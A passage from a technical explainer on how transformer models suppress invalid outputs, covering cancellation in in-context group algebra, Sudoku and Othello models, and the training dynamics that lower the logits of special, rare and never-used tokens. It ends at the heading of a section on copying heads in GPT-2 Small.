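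The student then repeated the first input at the end of a sequence, so that the right answer was a number that had already appeared as an output. The model gave 99.91% of the probability to the only unused number, which was wrong. A larger model with two heads, trained on data in which 30% of the sequences repeated an input, gave 99.85% to the right answer on a similar test. Elimination and recall give the same answer on the original sequences, so accuracy there could not have shown which one a model was using.

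### Algebra with letters that change their meaning

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model rules out answers in a task where it has to work out from the context which ones are impossible. The sequences list facts about finite groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, such as addition modulo 5. Each sequence gives facts such as bb = c and ends with a query such as bc =.

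The researchers reassigned the letters to elements at random for every sequence. A letter's embedding therefore can't encode which element it stands for, so the model can't use the waves that solve modular addition with fixed numbers. Their main model has four layers with eight heads each, and its vocabulary consists of 16 letters, the equals sign and the comma.

The model can often copy the answer from an earlier appearance of the same fact, or of that fact with its letters swapped. On test queries where neither was available, two rules that eliminate answers could solve most of the cases. A rule about the identity element covered 28.7%, and a rule about answers already used covered another 39.1%.

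#### Lowering the identity element

The identity element leaves every other element unchanged, as zero does in addition. If e is the identity, the answer to ex = is x. The model reaches this answer with two heads in its last layer. One raises both letters in the query, and the other lowers the identity. With invented numbers, the sum is:

| Contribution | e | x | Other letters |
|---|---|---|---|
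| Head that raises both query letters | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Head that lowers the identity | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **+4** | **0** |

The additive and contrastive heads in Adhikari's name model divide the work in much the same way.

The head that lowers the identity's logit is also the model's main copying head. When the query matches an earlier fact, this head attends to that fact's answer and raises its logit, even if the researchers have replaced the answer with a wrong one. When the query contains the identity, the head attends to earlier facts about the identity and lowers the identity's logit. The head's OV circuit is fixed, so the change of sign must come from the vectors it reads. By the last layer, the vector at a position may encode both which letter is there and whether the fact involves the identity. Todd and colleagues don't trace how earlier layers would supply this information.

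The researchers tested the two effects by intervention. The output of the last attention layer differs between queries with and without the identity, mainly along one direction. The researchers took 5,000 queries that did not involve the identity and added a multiple of this direction to the output. The model then answered with one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time, and gave the two letters nearly equal logits. So this direction controls whether the logits of both letters rise, but not which letter's logit is higher.

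To make the model choose, they also replaced an earlier fact with a false one suggesting that one of the query letters was the identity. The model answered with the right letter 96.1% of the time when the false fact suggested the left, and with the left letter 79.6% of the time when it suggested the right. A false fact often misled the model even without the added direction, but subtracting the direction restored the correct answer in 97.0% of cases.

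These results show that a model can treat an ordinary letter as the identity, and that raising the logits of the query letters and choosing between them are partly separate steps. They are weaker evidence about which head lowers the logits of invalid answers, because a false fact changes the input to the whole model. The evidence for that head comes from projecting its output onto the vocabulary.

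#### Cancelling answers already used

In a group, combining b with two different elements always gives two different results. If bb = c, then bc can't also be c. This is the cancellation law, and it also holds when the shared letter is on the right. Consider this sequence:

bb = c, bd = a, dc = b, bc =

The facts that begin with b rule out c and a. The fact with c in the second place, dc = b, rules out b. The only letter left in the group is d, so the answer is d.

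The model also has to keep down the letters that don't belong to this group, because a sequence can mix several groups. Todd and colleagues describe the computation as one set minus another: the letters connected with the query, minus the answers that the cancellation law excludes. In logits, with invented numbers, it looks like this:

| Contribution | a | b | c | d | Letters from other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
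| Membership of the group | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Facts with b on the left | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts with c on the right | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **+4** | **0** |

Two heads in the last layer match the second and third rows. One places 74.4% of its attention on the answers of facts that share the query's left letter, and the other places 57.1% on the answers of facts that share the query's right letter. Both lower the logits of the letters they attend to. Other heads also contribute, so the researchers looked for the two sets in the combined output of the attention layer.

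The researchers trained two 16-dimensional subspaces of the 1,024-dimensional output, one for the membership set and one for the excluded answers. To test the membership subspace, they replaced that part of one sequence's output with the same part from a second sequence. If the subspace carries the membership set, the model should combine the second sequence's membership set with the first sequence's excluded answers. It gave the predicted answer in over 99% of cases. The subspace for excluded answers was only about 75% accurate, and nearly all the failures involved the identity. When the researchers left out queries involving the identity, this subspace also worked almost perfectly. So the model seems to lower the identity's score by a different route than it uses for cancelled answers.

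The researchers trained the subspaces to produce the predicted answers, so a high score is weaker evidence than the same score from a subspace chosen in advance. The evidence is more convincing because subspaces trained in most other parts of the model could not control the membership set, and neither of the two subspaces worked in place of the other.

The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal vectors, to detect each letter in the two sets. The probe directions had an average cosine similarity with the matching unembedding vectors of +0.38 for group members and −0.17 for excluded answers. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) The signs fit the idea that one subspace raises letters' scores and the other lowers them, though the negative alignment for excluded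 answers is weak.

Cancellation also works outside groups. The model did poorly overall on quasigroups, which obey the cancellation law but lack some other properties of groups. On quasigroup queries that cancellation could settle, its accuracy reached 100% with around 50 facts. For ordinary groups, accuracy on cancellation queries rose from 57% with five facts to 97% with 50, then fell to 76% with 200. It may have fallen because more irrelevant facts compete for each head's attention, but the researchers did not test this.

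The model learned to raise the logits of plausible letters before it learned to lower those of wrong ones. Early in training, it could identify the members of a group and raise the logits of both letters in an identity query, which gave it about 50% accuracy on those queries. It then learned to copy, and only afterward improved on identity and cancellation queries, both at the same time. Todd and colleagues suggest that these two skills developed together because both depend on lowering a token's logit.

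### Sudoku: lowering digits that are already present

Sudoku's ban on repeating a digit in a row, column or 3 × 3 box works much like the cancellation law. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* studies a Sudoku model with eight layers of eight heads each, trained on the steps of a program that solves puzzles. Each of the model's 729 main tokens stands for placing one digit in one cell, such as a 7 in row 3, column 5. A few other tokens mark events such as the end of the clues or the failure of a guess. The model filled 98.4% of cells correctly on 150,000 new puzzles.

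A sum of penalties works well for this rule. The model can lower a placement's score once for each conflict in the cell's row, column and box. One conflict has to be enough to put an illegal placement below the legal ones, but it doesn't matter if extra conflicts lower it further.

The model's internal vectors are organised around these three checks. Linear probes identified exactly which digits were present in each row, column and box from the middle layers onward. Similar probes for the digit in each cell were only about 80% accurate. The model can determine whether a digit is allowed in an empty cell without representing the contents of every other cell separately.

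To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took a board just before a digit was placed. They changed the parts of the residual stream that record whether that digit is present in the cell's row, column and box, using values from just after the placement. Making this change at the fourth layer lowered the placement's average logit from 16.8 to −7.9 and changed the model's top prediction in more than 99% of cases. The new top prediction was legal on the original board 73% of the time, so the change usually redirected the model rather than simply breaking it.

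#### What the attention heads write

Many heads in the middle layers attend mostly to one box, or to a group of three rows or three columns. One head, for example, reads from three neighbouring columns. If one of those columns already contains a 7, the head lowers the logit of 7 in every cell of that column and slightly raises it in the other two. If a column has no 7, the head raises the logit of 7 throughout that column. Heads that specialise in rows and boxes show the same pattern.

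A single head can affect this many tokens at once because related tokens have similar unembedding vectors. The vectors for two placements of the same digit in the same row have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, or 0.37 if the placements are also in the same box. The vectors for unrelated placements are almost perpendicular. A head can therefore lower the logits of all nine placements of 7 in a row by writing a vector that points away from their shared direction.

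The researchers tested three heads by replacing each head's output at the end of the clues with its average over 1,280 puzzles. They then measured the logits of placements that were illegal because the digit was already in the region the head covers. As a control, they measured the logits of illegal placements in another region of the same type.

| Head | Region | Change in illegal placements there | Change in the control region |
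|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Each head suppresses illegal placements in its own region, and replacing it doesn't weaken the rule in other regions. The changes are small compared with the drop of almost 25 in the earlier experiment, but that experiment altered the row, column and box together. Each ablation here replaced only one head, and some regions have several.

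The ablation also understates the difference each head makes between a digit that is present and one that is absent, because the average output already includes puzzles in which the digit is present. If a digit is present in a region in 30% of puzzles, replacing the head's output with the average removes only 70% of the difference between the two cases. A measured change of 1.43 would then correspond to a difference of about 2.0, if later layers add nothing. The ablation can't show how much of that difference comes from lowering present digits and how much from raising absent ones.

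#### Raising all nine digits of a forced cell

Ruling out illegal placements is not enough to choose the next one, because an empty cell may have three legal digits, only one of which belongs in the finished puzzle. The program that produced the training data fills all cells with only one legal digit left, called naked singles, in random order before it tries anything else. The model therefore has to find such a cell as well as its digit.

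The digit is mostly settled before the last MLP layer. When the researchers applied the logit lens just before that layer to about 1.07 million naked singles, the right digit already had the highest logit of the nine digits in 98.77% of cases.

The last MLP layer then raises the whole cell. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers calculated each neuron's average activation when a given cell had one legal digit, then subtracted its highest average activation for any other number of legal digits. The difference was close to zero for nearly all pairs of cell and neuron, but above 3.0 for 91 neurons. Of the cells, 71 have one such neuron and the other 10 have two.

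Each of these neurons raises all nine digits of its cell by almost the same amount, including the eight that are illegal. This works because the earlier layers have already separated the digits. The following invented example compares a forced cell, where only 7 is legal, with a cell where both 2 and 5 are legal:

| Placement | Before the last MLP layer | Added by the neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
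| 7 in the forced cell | 6 | +11 | 17 |
| Each other digit in the forced cell | −4 | +11 | 7 |
| 2 in the other cell | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 in the other cell | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Before the last layer, the three legal placements are tied, with about a third of the probability each. Afterwards, 7 in the forced cell has more than 99.9%. The neuron raises all nine digits in that cell equally, so 7 still leads the others by 10. The increase doesn't cancel in the softmax because it applies only to those nine tokens, not the whole vocabulary. But if the earlier layers had put the wrong digit first, neurons like this one would have raised the probability of that mistake too.

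#### Why +3.00 and 11.4 can both be right

The paper gives two very different measurements of these neurons. Multiplying their output weights by the unembedding gives an average increase of 3.00 for the cell's nine digits. Ablating the neurons by replacing each one's activation with its average lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4.

The paper describes the +3.00 as the increase from a neuron firing. But the calculation uses the output weights, not the activation, so the figure is better read as the increase per unit of activation. The researchers chose these neurons because their average activation is more than 3.0 higher when the cell is forced. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected contribution of more than 9, even for a cell with one neuron.

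The ten cells with two neurons account for some of the rest, because the ablation removed both. There are 91 neurons for 81 cells, or about 1.12 per cell. If ablation lowered each neuron's activation by 3.4 on average, the total would be

$$3.00 \times 3.4 \times 1.12 \approx 11.4$$

The value 3.4 was chosen to match the result, so this calculation shows only that the two measurements are compatible. A change in the final LayerNorm's scale could also explain part of the gap.

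The control provides some evidence of this. The ablation experiment used 1,000 boards with two naked singles and removed only the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The logit for the correct digit in the other forced cell rose by 0.66. Based on the weights, each neuron directly lowers the logits for placements in other cells by only about 0.02 or 0.03 per unit of activation, so removing that effect would raise those logits by about 0.1. No later layer could have added the rest, so it probably came from the final LayerNorm.

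The ablation lowered the chosen placement's probability by 0.59. The two forced placements together had held most of the probability, so nearly all of the chosen one's share went to the other. This is strong evidence that the neurons determine which forced cell the model fills. It also suggests that direct penalties did not cause all of the drop of almost 25 in the earlier experiment. Marking the only legal digit as already present would probably keep the cell's neuron from firing, which would also remove the increase for that cell.

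All of these results come from one model trained on one kind of solution. The researchers did not fully explain how the heads select the positions they read. The neurons they identified deal with naked singles, which are cells where only one digit is possible. When there are no naked singles, the program that produced the training data looks for a digit with only one possible place in a row, column or box, and the model needs another way to find that digit.

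### Legal moves in Othello

In Othello, elimination covers only part of the rules. A player must move to an empty square, so each move permanently rules out the square it fills. But the new disc must also trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, which requires a particular pattern on the board.

Most research on this game uses OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on random legal games. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that its first-layer heads pass information about which squares have been played to later positions. For each played square, the heads write a vector roughly opposite to the direction that represents the square as empty, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. Immediately after the first attention layer, a linear probe could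 identify empty squares with 98.9% accuracy.

Whether a move traps a line of discs depends on several squares together, and MLP neurons compute much of this. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 with short sets of yes-or-no questions about the board. When they removed the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move legal, the move's logit fell by 1.61 on average if that pattern was present, and by 0.72 if a different pattern made the same move legal. These neurons mostly support legal moves. An Othello move needs such a pattern to be legal, whereas a Sudoku placement is legal if nothing conflicts with it. Removing the neurons did not eliminate the model's support for these moves, so other parts of the model must also support them.

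Illegal moves become harder for OthelloGPT to rule out as the board fills. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves over 1,000 games. It stayed low throughout but generally rose, reaching 7.1% at move 58. By then at most three squares are empty, so the model has to suppress at least 57 illegal moves in favor of one to three legal ones. The set complement task has the same difficulty near the end of its list.

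On the other hand, the decision may become simpler late in the game, because most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often as the game went on. They suggest that the model may then use simpler rules, based on features such as whether a square is empty and what surrounds it. But changing the model's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so any simpler rules work alongside that representation.

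## Keeping special tokens and never-used tokens from being predicted

Unlike an occupied square in Othello, BOS is a wrong prediction on every input. So is PAD, which fills out shorter sequences to a common length. Many vocabularies also have entries that never occur in the training text. For example, in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) trained models with 50,304 vocabulary entries on text split by GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257 tokens. Nothing in the architecture marks the other 47 entries as invalid, so the models have to learn to give them low logits.

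### How training lowers a token that is never right

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, called the target. Let $h$ be the final residual vector after LayerNorm, and let $y_v$ be 1 if token $v$ is the target and 0 if it isn't. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive the gradient of the loss for the token's unembedding vector:

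$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_v} = (p_v - y_v)\,h$$

A step of ordinary gradient descent moves $u_v$ the opposite way, by $-\eta\,(p_v - y_v)\,h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the colour example, where green is the target, the step looks like this:

| Token | $p_v$ | $y_v$ | $p_v - y_v$ | Movement of $u_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.975 | 1 | −0.025 | towards $h$ |
| red | 0.018 | 0 | +0.018 | away from $h$ |
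| blue | 0.007 | 0 | +0.007 | away from $h$ |
| BOS | 0.0003 | 0 | +0.0003 | away from $h$ |

Red's vector moves away from the residual vector $h$ on this input, but towards $h$ on inputs where Red is the target. BOS is never the target, so every training step moves its vector away from the current $h$.

The push weakens as it succeeds, because its size is proportional to $p_v$. If $h$ and the rest of the model stay fixed and $p_v$ is already small, then after $t$ steps

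$$\frac{1}{p_v} \approx \frac{1}{p_0} + \eta\,\lVert h \rVert^2\, t$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability. Going from 0.1% to 0.01% therefore takes ten times as many steps as going from 1% to 0.1%, and each of these reductions lowers the logit by about 2.3. The logit has no lower limit but falls more and more slowly.

Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. A small gradient that keeps pointing in the same direction can still produce large steps, so the logit can fall much faster than this formula predicts.

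### The constant part of the residual stream

The residual vector changes with the input, so a fixed unembedding vector can lower a logit in every context only if it points against a component that all the residual vectors share. Suppose two contexts have residual vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the model gives a never-used token a probability of 10% in both. Training pushes the token's unembedding vector in proportion to −(0.3, 0.1) in the first context and −(0.3, −0.1) in the second. The second components cancel, so the sum is −(0.6, 0), which points against the shared component. An unembedding vector of (−4, 0), which has this direction, gives the token a logit of −12 in both contexts.

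If the residual vectors were (0, 1) and (0, −1) instead, the pushes would cancel, and no vector would give the token a negative logit in both contexts. The model could still keep the token's probability low by leaving its logit at zero and raising the right answer's logit in each context. For example, answers with the vectors (0, 12) and (0, −12) would get a logit of 12 in the first and second contexts, respectively.

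The first method requires a vector that gives negative logits in every context. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, proved that such a vector exists exactly when no weighted average of the residual vectors, with positive weights, is zero. They also showed that one almost always exists in models with LayerNorm. When one exists and everything else in the model is fixed, the best unembedding vector for a word that never appears is infinitely long.

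The formula for LayerNorm shows why. Before LayerNorm multiplies each entry by its weight $\gamma_i$ and adds its bias $\beta_i$, the entries sum to zero. If a token's unembedding vector has entries $c/\gamma_i$, where $c$ is any constant, the varying part of the residual stream cancels and the logit is

$$c \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i}$$

on every input. Unless that sum happens to be zero, the model can choose $c$ to make a constant penalty of any size. RMSNorm skips the centring and usually has no $\beta$, so models that use it need another source for the constant part.

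There are several other sources:

- An unembedding bias, if the model has one, adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. Its gradient is simply $p_v - y_v$.
- Learned position embeddings have an average that is present at every position, as well as a part that differs between positions.
- In a model that always answers after the same marker, the direct path from that marker is the same on every input.

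The model in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* is an example of the last case. Its vocabulary has 114 tokens, but the answer is always 0 or 1, and it has no LayerNorm or unembedding bias. The third input token is always the same, so its embedding and position embedding could together lower the logits of the other 112 tokens without using the two input numbers.

Attention to BOS can also provide a constant. If each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, BOS at the start can attend only to itself, so at each layer its vector is the same for every input. A head that gives BOS a steady weight therefore adds the same vector each time. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found a similar effect in LLaMA2-7B.

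The 2024 paper used a prompt beginning "Summer is warm." and found that what each position read from the two tokens that drew most of the attention, "Summer" and the first full stop, was nearly identical at every position, so it acted as a bias. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a follow-up in which a GPT-2 model trained with an explicit bias in its attention layers no longer concentrated attention on such tokens. These experiments show that attention can supply a constant, but not which logits the constant lowers. If a head's attention to BOS varies, what it reads from BOS can carry information instead. In the counting model, for example, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* found that BOS is evidence for a low count.

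### How low is low enough

Suppose one token is valid and $k$ invalid tokens all have logits $g$ below it. The invalid tokens' total probability is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{k e^{-g}}{1 + k e^{-g}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \ln\frac{k(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

The table gives the gap for several numbers of invalid tokens:

| Invalid tokens | $k$ | Gap for a total of 1% | Gap for a total of 0.1% |
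|---|---|---|---|
| Two structural tokens | 2 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Tokens that are never counts in the counting model | 12 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Unused entries beyond GPT-2's vocabulary | 47 | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| Tokens other than 0 and 1 in the 114-token model | 112 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| Almost all of a language model's vocabulary | 50,000 | 15.4 | 17.7 |

Ten times as many invalid tokens raise the required gap by only 2.3. When several tokens are valid, we measure the gap from the log of the sum of their exponentiated logits. If ten valid tokens are equally likely, the gap needed below each of them is therefore 2.3 smaller than with a single valid token.

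The formula doesn't determine which $\varepsilon$ training will reach. Giving invalid tokens a total probability of 0.1% adds only about 0.001 to the loss, while GPT-2 Small's total loss is about 2.8 on the text used in the LayerNorm experiments. Lowering their probability further would therefore reduce the loss very little.

### What weight decay and shared embeddings change

Weight decay keeps shrinking a never-used token's vector towards zero. Under ordinary gradient descent with a fixed $h$, the vector settles where the shrinkage balances the push:

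$$p_v = \frac{\lambda\,|z_v|}{\eta\,\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of the vector that each step removes, and $z_v$ is the token's negative logit. If $\lambda / (\eta\lVert h\rVert^2)$ is 0.00001 and the valid tokens' exponentials sum to 1, the logit settles at about −9.3, which gives the token a probability of about 0.009%. Without weight decay, the logit would keep falling.

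*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) proves a related result for a simplified model whose residual stream has at least as many dimensions as its vocabulary has tokens. As the penalty on large weights approaches zero, the logit differences between tokens that can follow a context approach their true log odds. Meanwhile, the logits as a whole grow without limit, separating those tokens from the ones that never follow. Adhikari's name model is wide enough, with eight dimensions for eight tokens. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

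Many models use one matrix for both the input embeddings and the unembedding, which is called weight tying. If the matrices are separate, the input embedding of a token that never appears in the input gets no gradient. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) points out that this embedding stays near its initial value or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, while the token's unembedding vector changes at every step. With tying, those changes also apply to the token's input embedding.

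A tied model uses the BOS vector as input at the start of every sequence, but the output gradient always pushes that same vector against the residual stream. Ignoring LayerNorm, the direct path also raises the BOS logit at the BOS position, because it adds the vector's dot product with itself, which is positive. Some other component has to cancel this, because BOS never follows BOS.

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found that the output role tends to shape a tied matrix more than the input role does. Tied matrices resembled the unembedding matrices of comparable untied models more than their input embeddings, because output gradients dominate early in training. Scaling the input gradients reduced the imbalance, which supports this explanation. The result concerns the matrix as a whole, so it doesn't show how a model resolves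 the conflict between the two roles for BOS.

### Tokens that are right only at some positions

A separator such as MOS and an end-of-sequence token both need a penalty that changes with position. Training moves such a token's unembedding vector towards the residual vectors at positions where the token is the correct prediction and away from those at other positions. The token's logit can therefore depend on whatever differs between the two sets of residual vectors.

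In the algebra sequences that Todd and colleagues studied, a fact such as bb = c followed by a comma takes five tokens. The token after an equals sign or a comma is always a letter, a rule the direct path can encode. The token after a letter may be another letter, an equals sign or a comma, depending on the letter's place in the fact. The direct path uses only the current letter, so it can't distinguish these cases. Position embeddings could distinguish them if the facts always start at the same positions.

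By the gap formula, when the next token should be a letter, the logits of the equals sign and the comma must both be about 7.6 below the correct letter's to keep their total probability at 0.1%. When the next token should be an equals sign, its logit must be about 9.7 above those of the other 17 tokens, if those are all equal, to keep the others' total at 0.1%. If the correct letter in the first case and the other 17 tokens in the second all have a logit of 0, the equals sign's logit has to be about 17 higher in the second case than in the first.

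Position alone is not enough when sequences vary in length. For example, ending a sorted list at the right place depends on whether the output has as many digits as the input, and the model can get that information only through attention.

### Positions that the loss leaves out

The training loss often covers only some positions. Predictions at the other positions contribute no gradient, so nothing directly trains the model to give invalid tokens low probability there.

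Suppose the loss covers only the answer position, where the residual vector is (1, 0), and training has given BOS the unembedding vector (−10, 0). The logit for BOS is −10 there, but +5 at an earlier position where the residual vector is (−0.5, 1). The model may therefore be perfectly accurate on its task and still predict BOS at positions the loss doesn't cover. The BOS logit may also be low at those positions if they share the constant part of the residual vector that the BOS vector opposes, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

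Whether the model learns to predict PAD depends on the same choice. If the loss skips positions where PAD comes next, PAD is never a target, and training lowers its probability, as it does for BOS. If the loss includes those positions, PAD is often the correct next token after a text ends, and the model has to learn when to predict it.

Qi and Zhong avoided both problems in the sorting task. They left the outputs over the unsorted list unspecified and defined logits only for the ten digits, so BOS and the separator MOS had no logits. This makes the sorting sum easier to study, but the model provides no evidence about how transformers suppress special tokens.

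### Rare tokens in trained models

The gradient argument applies almost unchanged to rare tokens, because a rare token is a wrong answer at nearly every position. Gao and colleagues saw the effect in a Transformer trained to translate English into German, whose word vectors lay in a narrow cone, with a positive cosine similarity between almost every pair. They proved that, under certain conditions, the best vector for a rare word is close to the best vector for a word that never appears, which would explain why rare words' vectors are near one another.

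*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation in a six-layer language model. The rarest 20% of tokens drifted away from the rest first, and the other tokens followed. Freezing the rare tokens' vectors at their starting values raised a measure of how evenly all the vectors spread out, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.29 to 0.74. The researchers then blocked different parts of the gradient on rare tokens separately and found that most of the drift came from the part that pushes them away from contexts where the target is a more common token.

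This push can suppress rare tokens too much, even where they are the correct next token. When Yu and colleagues weakened it according to each token's rarity, the model's perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, while its overall perplexity stayed at 15.5. The number of different rare tokens in its generated text rose from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in human text.

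#### Why the shared drift is not itself suppression

The push away from $h$ can't explain the whole drift. The values of $p_v - y_v$ sum to zero over the vocabulary, because the probabilities sum to one and there is one target. Under ordinary gradient descent, the target's unembedding vector therefore moves towards $h$ by exactly as much as the other tokens' vectors together move away from it, so the average unembedding vector never changes.

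Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk showed that Adam breaks this balance by scaling each token's step separately. Adam's running average of squared gradients was roughly proportional to token frequency, so a token a million times rarer than another gets an effective learning rate about 1,000 times higher. They tested this with Coupled Adam, which uses the same scale for every token's vector. In models with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Coupled Adam reduced the length of the average vector from 82% of the vectors' average length to 3%, and lowered the loss from 3.03 to 2.97.

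The benefit was less consistent in larger models. With 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens, the loss was almost the same with Adam (2.131) and Coupled Adam (2.129). When trained on a quarter of the data, the model did slightly worse with Coupled Adam. The models still learned well without most of the shared drift.

The drift is unnecessary because moving every unembedding vector by $\mu$ adds the same amount, $\mu \cdot h$, to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax's output. A never-used token is suppressed only to the extent that its vector differs from those of valid tokens. To stabilise training, Stollenwerk and colleagues subtracted the average unembedding vector from every unembedding vector after each step, which kept the logits small without changing the probabilities.

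Two other common ways to limit large logits affect never-used tokens differently. Z-loss penalises the squared log of the softmax's denominator. A very negative logit adds almost nothing to the denominator, so z-loss doesn't stop a single token's logit from falling. Soft-capping squeezes every logit into a fixed range, typically from −30 to 30. That still allows a gap of up to 60 between two logits, far more than the 17.7 needed to suppress 50,000 invalid tokens.

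### Word frequency in the output layer

A penalty on a never-used token can be seen as an extreme case of adjusting for frequency. If a model had no information about the context, its best logit for each token would be the natural log of the token's frequency, plus a constant. A token that appears once in ten million tokens would have a logit 13.8 lower than one that appears once in ten, and a token that never appears would have no finite best logit.

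Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found such an adjustment in the final LayerNorm bias of GPT-2. The dot product of this bias with a token's unembedding vector is the constant amount the bias adds to that token's logit. In GPT-2 Small, the ranking of tokens by this amount correlated with their ranking by frequency at 0.78.

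Removing the bias made GPT-2 Small's average prediction differ more from the token frequencies in the training text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models it rose to only 0.17, so those models must handle frequency mainly in other ways. MLP neurons can also adjust for frequency.

BERT, a model that fills in missing words, has both a final LayerNorm bias and a separate bias for every token. The per-token bias could store token frequencies directly, but removing it from the base model raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing the LayerNorm bias raised it to 0.39. Training may therefore put most of a constant penalty elsewhere even when a model has an obvious place for it.

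Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that weakening the bias in GPT-2 may also suppress the end-of-sequence token, because it is frequent. If so, the constant part of the sum favours this token, and the parts that depend on context have to lower its score until the text ends. Their experiments measured frequency across the vocabulary, so they don't show how the model handles special tokens in particular.

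### Under-trained tokens

Ordinary language models also have tokens that almost never appeared in their training text. A common reason is that developers build the tokenizer from text other than the model's training text. Another is that tokenizers keep the fragments they merge into longer tokens. GPT-2, for example, has a token for the username " TheNitromeFan" and another for its fragment " TheNitrome".

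Land and Bartolo used the gradient argument to find such tokens. Training pushes the unembedding vectors of all never-used tokens in similar ways, so these vectors should point in a similar direction. They averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused and looked for other vectors close to that average. In the open model OLMo, this and related measures tracked how often each token appeared in training, across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo interpret the shared direction as a constant vector that lets the model give these tokens very negative logits.

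To confirm the candidates, they wrote repetitive prompts that should make a model repeat a given token, and counted the tokens whose probability stayed below 1%. They tested about 1,000 candidates in each of these models:

| Model | Confirmed tokens | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 14 | built from the model's own training data |
| OLMo 7B | 178 | same tokenizer family as Pythia, different training data |
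| GPT-2 XL | 67 | GPT-2's own |
| GPT-J 6B | 200 | GPT-2's, different training data |

The comparison supports the explanation that mismatched data leaves tokens unused. But a model may fail to repeat a token because its output is suppressed, or because the token's input embedding is almost untrained and the model can't recognise what to copy. Measuring the token's direct contributions would help separate the two causes.

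For a more controlled reference, *MUTANT* (2025) added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data to a tied one-billion-parameter model, then searched for ordinary tokens with similar vectors. It found far fewer with a tokenizer that included multi-word tokens than with a standard one. Under-trained tokens remain common in code models. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of those in StarCoder2 came from variable names and their parts, which the paper attributes to tokenizers overfitting to large code repositories.

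### New tokens and forbidden tokens

Adding a token after training shows what happens without learned suppression. *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* (Hewitt, 2021) added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to GPT-2 Small with small random vectors, which gave them logits near zero. GPT-2 Small's ordinary logits are often very negative, so a logit near zero is higher than all of them, and the model continued a sentence about dogs with only the new names. GPT-2 Large didn't have this problem, because its logits are at a different level.

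This rules out one of the two methods from the example with two contexts, at least for GPT-2 Small. The logit of an unused entry in its vocabulary can't stay at zero while the logits of valid tokens rise above it, but has to fall along with the rest.

To fix this, Hewitt gave each new token the average of the existing unembedding vectors. The new token's logit is then the average of the existing logits, so its probability can't exceed one divided by the new vocabulary size, or about 0.002% for GPT-2. This needs no training, because nearly every token is wrong in any given context and the average logit is already low.

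A program that runs a model can instead mask a token by setting its logit to minus infinity before the softmax. The token's probability becomes zero, and the other tokens' probabilities grow in proportion. If a model gives PAD 40%, A 45% and B 15%, masking PAD leaves A with 75% and B with 25%. The mask would also hide whether the model had learned to suppress PAD.

Masking a token during training too would prevent the model from learning to suppress it. The token's probability would always be zero, so the gradient on its logit would also be zero, and its vector would change only through weight decay or its use as an input embedding. Without the mask, the model might then predict the token. Masking also requires the program to identify the invalid tokens. A fixed list is enough for PAD, but to forbid an illegal digit in Sudoku, the program would have to keep track of the board.

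## Copying a word and holding back the copy in small language models

Words that have appeared in a text tend to appear again, so a language model can lower its loss by copying earlier words. Copying also causes mistakes, such as finishing "All's fair in love and" with "love". GPT-2 Small has attention heads that raise the logits of earlier words, and other heads that lower those logits. Researchers first described the two kinds together while studying a task about names.

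### Choosing between Mary and John

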